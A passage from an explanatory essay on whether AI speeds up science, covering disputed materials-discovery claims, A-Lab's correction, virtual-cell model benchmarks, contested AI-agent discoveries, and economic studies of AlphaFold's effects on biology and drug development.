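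Among the critics, Cheetham and Seshadri find the overall compositions credible and the underlying approach sound, and Jakob and colleagues point out that an ordered structure can still help estimate the properties of a disordered material. But the claim of an almost tenfold expansion in known stable materials depends on counting entries that chemists would not count separately.

Microsoft ran into the same problem as DeepMind. It tested its crystal generator, MatterGen, by having one of the proposed crystals made in a laboratory, and the product was disordered. According to *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (2026), the product was identical to a compound reported in 1972 that was in MatterGen's training data.

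### A-Lab and its correction

A laboratory can test only a few predicted crystals by hand. A team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, working with DeepMind researchers, built a robotic laboratory called A-Lab. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 "novel" compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

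For each target, a model trained on published recipes suggests up to five sets of starting powders, and a second model chooses a temperature. Robots mix the powders, heat them, grind the product and put it in an X-ray machine. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks, and software compares that pattern with those expected from known and predicted crystals. If the target makes up less than half of the product, A-Lab uses the reactions it has observed so far to choose another recipe.

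*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined A-Lab's products and concluded that none was new. The group, led by Leslie Schoop at Princeton and Robert Palgrave at University College London, found that the software often fitted the X-ray patterns badly, or that known compounds explained them better. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the ordered compounds A-Lab was trying to make. Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the fitting was at a "completely novice human level". Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, had already responded to Palgrave's early criticism, saying that a person could do better but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

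In a 2026 *Author Correction* in *Nature*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, with the other four inconclusive. They dropped one further compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. Outside reviewers assessed the new analysis. They also write that they intended "novel" to mean new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". That is hard to reconcile with the original paper, where they wrote that, for 52 of the 58 targets, they knew of no earlier report of anyone making the compound.

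The corrected article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), no longer has "novel" in its title and gives a success rate of 36 out of 57, or 63%. It counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. By that definition, A-Lab can succeed without making anything new, so the correction keeps most of the identifications but drops the claim of discovery. The robots still ran hundreds of experiments without human help, which is a real achievement.

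A-Lab's results also show that computed stability is a poor guide to whether a recipe will work. The team found no clear relation between a target's computed stability and A-Lab's success in making it, although the range was narrow because nearly all the targets were stable or close to it. Slow reactions held back 11 of the 17 targets that A-Lab failed to make, and the stability calculation does not include reaction speed.

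### Virtual cells

A virtual cell is a model that predicts how a cell will respond to a change, such as a drug or the loss of a gene. Ideally, it would work for changes and cell types that nobody has tested, so that biologists could try thousands of experiments on a computer and carry out only the best in the laboratory. Most current models predict gene activity, which laboratories measure by counting the RNA copies of each gene in individual cells. The measurement destroys the cell, so researchers can't observe the same cell before and after a change and have to compare groups of treated and untreated cells.

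Developers first train models such as scGPT and Geneformer on data from tens of millions of cells, mostly untreated. The training procedure hides some of a cell's genes, and the model fills them in from the rest, much as a language model learns to fill in missing words. Developers then train the model further on experiments in which researchers switched genes on or off. They hope the first stage teaches the model which genes work together, so that it needs fewer of these experiments.

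Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested this hope in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. One of their tests used cells in which researchers had activated two genes at once. The baseline simply added the effects of the two genes, measured separately:

change(A and B) = change(A) + change(B)

If activating gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units on a logarithmic scale and activating gene B lowers it by 0.5, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.5. All the deep learning models had larger errors than the baseline. The baseline cannot predict interactions, in which the combined effect of two genes differs from the sum of their separate effects, but the models were poor at finding those too. For genes that were never altered in the training data, no deep learning model consistently beat a simple linear model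 or even the average response. Training on untreated cells helped the linear model only slightly, while training on other gene-altering experiments helped more. This suggests a shortage of the right kind of data, despite the millions of cells available.

Some model builders blame the scores used to compare models. Most alterations barely affect most genes, so a model that always predicts the average response can have a small error while revealing nothing about a particular gene. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller, Mejia and colleagues, 2025) argues that a useful score should clearly separate such an average from a repeat of the real experiment. Deep learning models beat the simple baselines on scores that passed this check. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, also reported better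 results than simple baselines for its model State, which learned from more than 100 million cells in experiments that altered them. These results weaken the claim that deep learning adds nothing, but a model that beats simple baselines only on some scores cannot yet replace experiments.

Arc set up the Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025 partly to settle such arguments. It measured about 300,000 human stem cells after turning down 300 genes, gave contestants the results for half of the genes, and kept back the results for another 100 as the final test. The test was blind, as in CASP, but the scoring was flawed. One of its three parts rewarded predictions that distinguished one gene's effect from another's, and contestants found they could raise this score by exaggerating the changes. Another part measured the average error, but its score could not fall below zero, so a team already at zero could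 exaggerate further without losing more points on that part. Arc added a separate prize for models that did well on a wider range of measures.

CASP's score would be much harder to exploit in this way, because a model scores well only by placing atoms close to their measured positions. Keeping the answers secret prevents contestants from copying them, but doesn't ensure the winning model is useful to biologists.

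### Building archives and contests on purpose

If AlphaFold depended on the PDB and CASP, funders could try to build their equivalents in other fields. *Common Task Method*, by Renaissance Philanthropy, an organisation that designs research programmes for donors, makes this case. It calls for a task with a clear mathematical definition, a high-quality public dataset, a numerical score and a continuously updated ranking. The biologist Erika DeBenedictis proposes adding the ability to generate new data on demand, which would help organisers detect models that merely fit the old data.

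New data would also make it easier to correct a poor choice of objective. Mike Frumkin, an adviser to Renaissance Philanthropy, argues that researchers may not know at first which objective will lead to a useful model, and that they find out by alternating between predictions and experiments. The Virtual Cell Challenge supports his argument. In materials science, the equivalent would be a laboratory that tries to make a random sample of predicted crystals and publishes both the failures and the successes.

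Cost is one obstacle, since even the lower estimates for recreating the PDB are $15 billion. Incentives may be as serious a problem. A good dataset benefits a whole field, but the people who build it often get less credit than those who achieve the best score on it, and journals may not consider it novel enough to publish. Renaissance Philanthropy adds that researchers tend to ask what dataset they could create with a grant of $500,000 to $1 million, rather than which dataset would transform their field. Another obstacle is that many chemistry datasets belong to companies.

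The organisation now offers to find out whether a field has suitable data and enough interested scientists, look for cheaper ways to collect more data, and bring funders together to pay for a programme. One of its examples is the Vesuvius Challenge, which released detailed scans of a papyrus scroll burnt in AD 79 and offered more than $1 million in prizes for reading it. The winners recovered over 2,000 Greek letters, about 5% of the text. That is encouraging evidence for contests, but anyone who reads Greek can recognise a readable passage, whereas checking each answer about a crystal or a cell requires an experiment. Contests can also narrow a field if researchers chase small gains in a score and neglect other ideas.

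### AI agents that gather evidence

AI agents might reduce the need for a large archive by searching for the evidence that a particular question requires. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) distinguishes agents that work only on a computer from hybrid systems that also run experiments. A-Lab, a hybrid system, could produce new evidence quickly, but its software was less good at interpreting it.

Google's AI co-scientist is an agent system of the first kind. Its agents propose hypotheses, criticise one another's proposals and rank them in a tournament of debates. Human scientists then choose what to test. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes the system and reports laboratory tests of some of its suggestions, including existing drugs that might work against a form of leukaemia.

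The best-known test concerned pieces of DNA that spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had already worked out that these pieces spread by taking tails from different viruses, but hadn't published the finding. The co-scientist ranked the same explanation first. *New Scientist* later reported that the system had access to an earlier paper from the group containing an important part of the answer, and Penadés said that the parts of the answer had already been published. Combining them is still useful, but less impressive than reaching the answer without them.

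A similar dispute followed Anthropic's announcement in September 2026 that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an unknown enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), CNN quoted Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, who called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't accuse anyone of deliberate copying, but suspected that people had steered the search more than Anthropic implied. Anthropic said that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery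 on its own?* (*The New York Times*, September 2026).

CASP rules out such prior knowledge by using unreleased structures. Ruling it out is harder with an agent that has read much of the scientific literature and whose users may tell it about unpublished results. A stricter test would record what the agent had access to and then check its hypothesis with an experiment that nobody had done. The enzyme system still needs such experiments, because its function was unknown as of early October.

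## Whether better predictions speed up discovery

DeepMind released AlphaFold2 in July 2021, along with about 365,000 predicted structures. Enough time has passed to see which problems the program left open, and for economists to measure how biologists changed their work.

### What AlphaFold left unsolved

AlphaFold2 typically predicts a protein in one default shape, but many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and many work only as parts of larger assemblies. Experimenters can measure a protein in the particular conditions that biologists often want to know about, such as when it is attached to a drug or in very salty water. Confident predictions can also be wrong. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, cite a comparison with about 100 measured structures, in which roughly 10% of the residues AlphaFold placed very confidently were meaningfully out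 of place.

Drug designers need to know exactly where a small molecule sits on a protein, because tiny changes matter. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026), couteiral, a computational biologist who refereed the AlphaFold2 paper, gives the example of doramapimod, an anti-inflammatory drug that failed in late trials. Adding or removing one methyl group, a carbon atom with three hydrogens, changes its potency 250-fold. AlphaFold3, which DeepMind released in 2024, predicts how proteins bind to such molecules, but its predictions can fail to reflect the chemistry. In one test, researchers took an enzyme that holds ATP, the cell's fuel molecule, in a pocket. They replaced every amino acid lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest one, which removed the side chains that anchor ATP. AlphaFold3 and three similar models still predicted that ATP would bind in the same place.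 They predicted this even when the researchers filled the pocket with a bulky amino acid, so that atoms in the predicted structures overlapped.

In couteiral's view, the models fail here because they have learned more about how proteins are related by evolution than about their physics. The signal from compensating mutations is strongest within a single protein, weaker between two proteins that bind each other, and absent for a drug, which has no evolutionary relatives. George Makhatadze of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute reached a similar conclusion. According to RPI (2026), he found that AlphaFold2 and RoseTTAFold2 gave implausible structures for variants of protein sequences, and that the accuracy estimates from every tool he tested were too high. He recommends checking predictions with physics simulations.

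couteiral recognises that this argument can go too far. Newly designed proteins have no evolutionary history either, yet AlphaFold2 is good at predicting whether they will fold as intended. A likely explanation is that evolutionary evidence helps the network find the right region among the possible shapes, while another part of the network has learned something like an energy function and can identify a good structure. Designers choose simple, stable shapes that are easy to find, so the network can predict them without evolutionary evidence.

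Some of these problems also lack the resources that AlphaFold2 had. For moving proteins, couteiral complains that there are no good tests with reference data. For drugs, a British project called OpenBind aims to measure up to a couple of thousand new complexes of proteins and small molecules a week, along with how strongly they bind. Couteiral plays down a shortage of data as the cause of the slowdown, but he argues for such projects, which suggests that the field lacks the right kind of data.

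In the summer of 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. John Jumper had announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic, and others moved to different Google projects or to Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's drug discovery spin-off. DeepMind said that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. The AlphaFold database and prediction server remain open.

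John Moult, who co-founded CASP, wasn't surprised. He told Scientific American that DeepMind had picked a problem where it could show "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded, and that it had then succeeded. He added that "a whole string" of related problems remained. His account fits Listgarten's argument fairly well, since DeepMind chose the part of structural biology with the clearest test and left after passing it.

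### Three studies of what biologists did next

Hill and Stein, economists at Northwestern and Berkeley, first asked whether predictions had replaced experiments. They counted new structures in the PDB from 2017 to early 2024, leaving out near-duplicates, and found almost no change in the rate. Near the end of the period, more than 60% of new deposits used data collected after AlphaFold2's release, so laboratories weren't just finishing old projects.

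AlphaFold's predictions made some experiments easier. Researchers usually interpret X-ray data by starting from a similar structure that is already known. Before AlphaFold2, they used this method about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a close solved relative than for proteins with one. By the end of the period studied, the gap was under ten points, and when researchers used the method to solve proteins without a close solved relative, they started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

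To measure the effect on other research, Hill and Stein used SwissProt, a curated database of important proteins. Only about 8% of its proteins had a measured structure before AlphaFold2. For these, a prediction added little, so they serve as the comparison group for the rest. The calculation is roughly

effect = (U_after / U_before) / (S_after / S_before) − 1,

where U is the number of papers on previously unsolved proteins and S the number on solved ones, not counting papers that report structures. If U rises from 10 to 12 while S stays at 100, the effect is 20%. Hill and Stein found an effect of 16–25%, depending on how they counted papers that cover several proteins, and 35–40% by 2024. Papers on unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold. The result shows that attention shifted towards these proteins, but not that biologists did more research in total.

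Andrea Pauli's laboratory had spent years trying to find out how a protein on zebrafish eggs recognises sperm. AlphaFold's structure of Tmem81, a sperm protein whose role in reproduction nobody knew, led the group to suspect that it joins two other sperm proteins to form a complex that the egg protein recognises. Experiments supported the idea.

Hill and Stein also counted published tests of whether small molecules act on a protein, as a measure of early drug research, and found no similar shift. This estimate is imprecise, since only 1% of the proteins had any such tests, and companies keep much of this work private. A US government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them, so there is no obvious shortage of targets. Hill and Stein suggest that a protein's structure is not enough to start a drug project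 when biologists still don't know what the protein does or whether it matters in a disease.

In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) measured AlphaFold2's coverage of 530,495 proteins, meaning the share of each protein's residues that it predicts with reasonable confidence. They tested whether experiments on proteins with high coverage grew faster after 2021, controlling for factors such as protein length and how much researchers had already studied the protein. Going from no coverage to full coverage raised the number of new structures by 41%, and the number of further structures of already solved proteins by 64%. Few proteins have almost no coverage, so comparing the best- and worst-covered quarters is more realistic, and it gives increases of 14% and 21%.

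Laboratories did not produce more first structures of unsolved proteins, and those they solved tended to be closer to known structures. New shapes of familiar proteins became 41% more common at full coverage, but folds unlike any in the archive became 62% rarer. Mohnen and Gans worry about the effect on future AI systems, which will learn from these structures. A laboratory gets little reward for an unusual structure's value as training data. However, their checks indicate that first structures were already declining among well-predicted proteins before AlphaFold2, so AlphaFold2 probably caused only part of that decline.

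Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*. They grouped proteins in the PDB that had at least 70% of their sequence in common, and counted a new structure as novel if nobody had deposited one from its group before the previous year. The share of new structures that were novel had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold2's release. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated in proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well and in papers that cite it. In a separate set of papers that use structural knowledge, the share that were about genes without a measured structure was 5.6 points above its earlier trend by 2025.

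| | Compared with | What counts as new ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Proteins that already had a structure | Papers on proteins without a measured structure | Up 16–25% |
| Mohnen and Gans | Proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts less well | First structures, distance from solved proteins, new folds | First structures not up; new folds down 62% |
| Sun and colleagues | The trend before 2021 | Structures from a cluster with no earlier entry | 4.4 points above trend |

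Much of the disagreement comes from these choices. If a laboratory solves the structure of a protein that shares half its sequence with a known one, Sun and colleagues would normally count it as novel, because it falls below their 70% threshold. Mohnen and Gans would count it as a first structure close to existing knowledge, and it would probably have a familiar fold. Both descriptions are accurate, so biologists could be solving more proteins that are new by the looser definition while solving fewer that meet the stricter one.

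The results on the number of experiments can also be reconciled. Mohnen and Gans's 41% is a difference between groups of proteins, whereas Hill and Stein counted the total. If laboratories had solved 100 well-predicted and 100 poorly predicted proteins before, and 117 and 83 afterwards, the first group would have gained 41% relative to the second without any change in the total. Mohnen and Gans interpret their result as an increase in activity, but it could instead come from laboratories shifting from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones. The results may also differ because Mohnen and Gans's data run to 2025 and the effect they measure grows over time.

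The 4.4-point estimate assumes that the earlier decline of 1.2 points a year would have continued. Over about three and a half years, that decline would have come to 4.2 points, so nearly all of the estimated gain is a fall that didn't happen. The decline might have levelled off anyway. Sun and colleagues also mention laboratories reopening after the pandemic and the arrival of other AI tools as possible causes, though neither easily explains why the change was concentrated in well-predicted proteins. The best-supported findings are that AlphaFold2 made experiments on unfamiliar proteins easier and drew other biologists towards them. Whether it also led laboratories to solve more unusual structures is still in doubt.

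### Drugs

Many medicinal chemists never expected predicted structures to transform their work. Derek Lowe, a chemist with long experience in the industry, argued in *Why AlphaFold won't revolutionise drug discovery*, a 2022 column in *Chemistry World*, that waiting for a protein structure rarely holds up a project. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, often because the target matters too little in the disease or because the drug does unexpected harm, and researchers can't tell either from the target's structure.

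A simple formula shows how little a faster step can contribute. If AI makes a share p of a project's time s times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose a drug takes 12 years, one of which goes on finding the structure of its target. Even if AI cut that year to nothing, the project would be only about 9% faster. Better choices could matter more than speed. If the success rate in trials rose from 10% to 20%, companies would need half as many candidates for each approved drug.

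Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis also runs, aims to improve those choices. Its drug design system, IsoDDE, estimates where a compound will bind and how tightly, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The company's president, Max Jaderberg, has written that the system can search for new molecules in days. IsoDDE is about twice as accurate as AlphaFold3 on the hardest cases, but couteiral notes that the company has published too little to show whether the gain comes from a better model or from private data.

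Tighter binding doesn't solve the problem Lowe raised of choosing the wrong target. Isomorphic Labs (2026) seems to accept that this matters, because it plans to work with partners on the biology of disease and to build its own capacity for clinical development. It also reports positive results from laboratory and animal-stage work on cancer and immune diseases. Jaderberg has gone further, saying, "Our hypothesis has been proven." But in early November he also said that the company's drug work was still preclinical, meaning that it had not reached tests in people (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round*). Although preclinical results can show that the company designs promising molecules, trials in people are needed to show that they make good drugs.

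Those trials are running late. In January 2026 Hassabis expected the first by the end of the year. When Isomorphic raised $5 billion in November, he declined to give a new date but said its regulatory submissions were on track and it would have more to announce in 2027. *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks* (Dina, 2026) also reports that the company has more than 20 programmes under way and that Hassabis wants a platform capable of "hundreds of drugs a year". Two days after the funding announcement, Merck became its fourth large pharmaceutical partner. As of late November, Isomorphic had not tested a drug in people, and no regulator had approved an AI-designed drug, according to *Nobelprijswinnaar Hassabis wil met AI alle ziektes uitbannen* (WATTBA, 2026).

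Other companies have got further. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a lung-scarring disease. In a trial with 71 patients, which the company and its collaborators published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging because the trial tested the choice of target as well as the molecule. But each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial was designed mainly to test safety.

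### Science as a whole

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects much larger gains. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Those five to ten years would begin when "powerful AI" arrives, by which he means systems that are more capable than Nobel prizewinners in most fields and can carry out long projects by themselves. He still promises AI-driven cures within a decade, according to Newsroom America's summary of a December 2026 article in *MIT Technology Review*. In the same article, Chris Boshoff of Pfizer describes AI as spreading gradually through drug development.

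Amodei's prediction amounts to a tenfold acceleration. By the formula above, a single project can become ten times faster only if AI speeds up at least 90% of it. In a 12-year drug project, at most 1.2 years of the work could stay at the old pace, and human trials alone usually take longer than that. Amodei acknowledges that experiments and trials take time, but argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so better drugs would give clear results sooner. Companies could also run many more projects at once, which would produce more drugs each year, though patients would still have to wait for the first ones.

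AlphaFold is only a partial test of Amodei's prediction. It made one step of research much easier, whereas he has in mind systems that would do nearly everything a biologist does, including inventing new methods and directing experiments. The lack of any measured rise in early drug research therefore doesn't refute his prediction, but it does show that removing one bottleneck can leave the next one in place.

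Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that more output would mean more progress. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), they note that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while the available measures suggest that progress stayed constant or slowed. If the obstacle to progress is absorbing and testing new ideas, a tool that produces more papers could make it worse. They compare this to adding lanes to a road when the delay is at a toll booth. They also worry that accurate predictions could lead scientists to keep poor theories for longer, much as astronomers made an Earth-centred model of the planets more accurate by adding circles to it.

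Progress is hard to measure, so the long slowdown they describe is open to dispute. AlphaFold also gives some evidence against their concern about theories, because biologists such as Pauli used its predictions to form testable explanations. But the warning about output applies to all three studies of AlphaFold, which count papers and structures rather than measuring how much biologists have learned.

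In May 2025 MIT asked for the withdrawal of a paper that had seemed to measure discovery more directly. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, described a company that had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in random order. It reported that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. MIT said it had no confidence in the origin or reliability of the data or in the research itself, but gave no details, citing student privacy. The paper therefore provides no evidence either way about whether AI speeds up discovery.

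In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Qianyue Hao and colleagues used a language model to identify research that relied on AI among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But the AI papers covered a range of topics about 5% narrower, and later papers that built on them engaged with one another 22% less. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, so the tools may not be responsible for all of the difference in output. The narrowing is harder to explain that way, but it may have occurred because scientists used AI first in fields that already had plenty of data.

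Sun and colleagues offer a way to reconcile such narrowing with their own results. Let z be how far a project lies from existing knowledge, and compare its chance of success with and without AI:

r(z) = chance with AI / chance without AI

Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 80% to 90% for a familiar protein and from 10% to 30% for an unfamiliar one. Then r is about 1.1 for the first and 3 for the second, so the unfamiliar protein becomes relatively more attractive. A tool that works well only where data are plentiful has the opposite effect. Sun and colleagues place AlphaFold2 among the tools that draw researchers towards less familiar work, because it gives useful predictions even for proteins with no close relatives whose structures have been solved. Mohnen and Gans found a fall in new folds, which suggests that this effect may not extend to the least familiar proteins.
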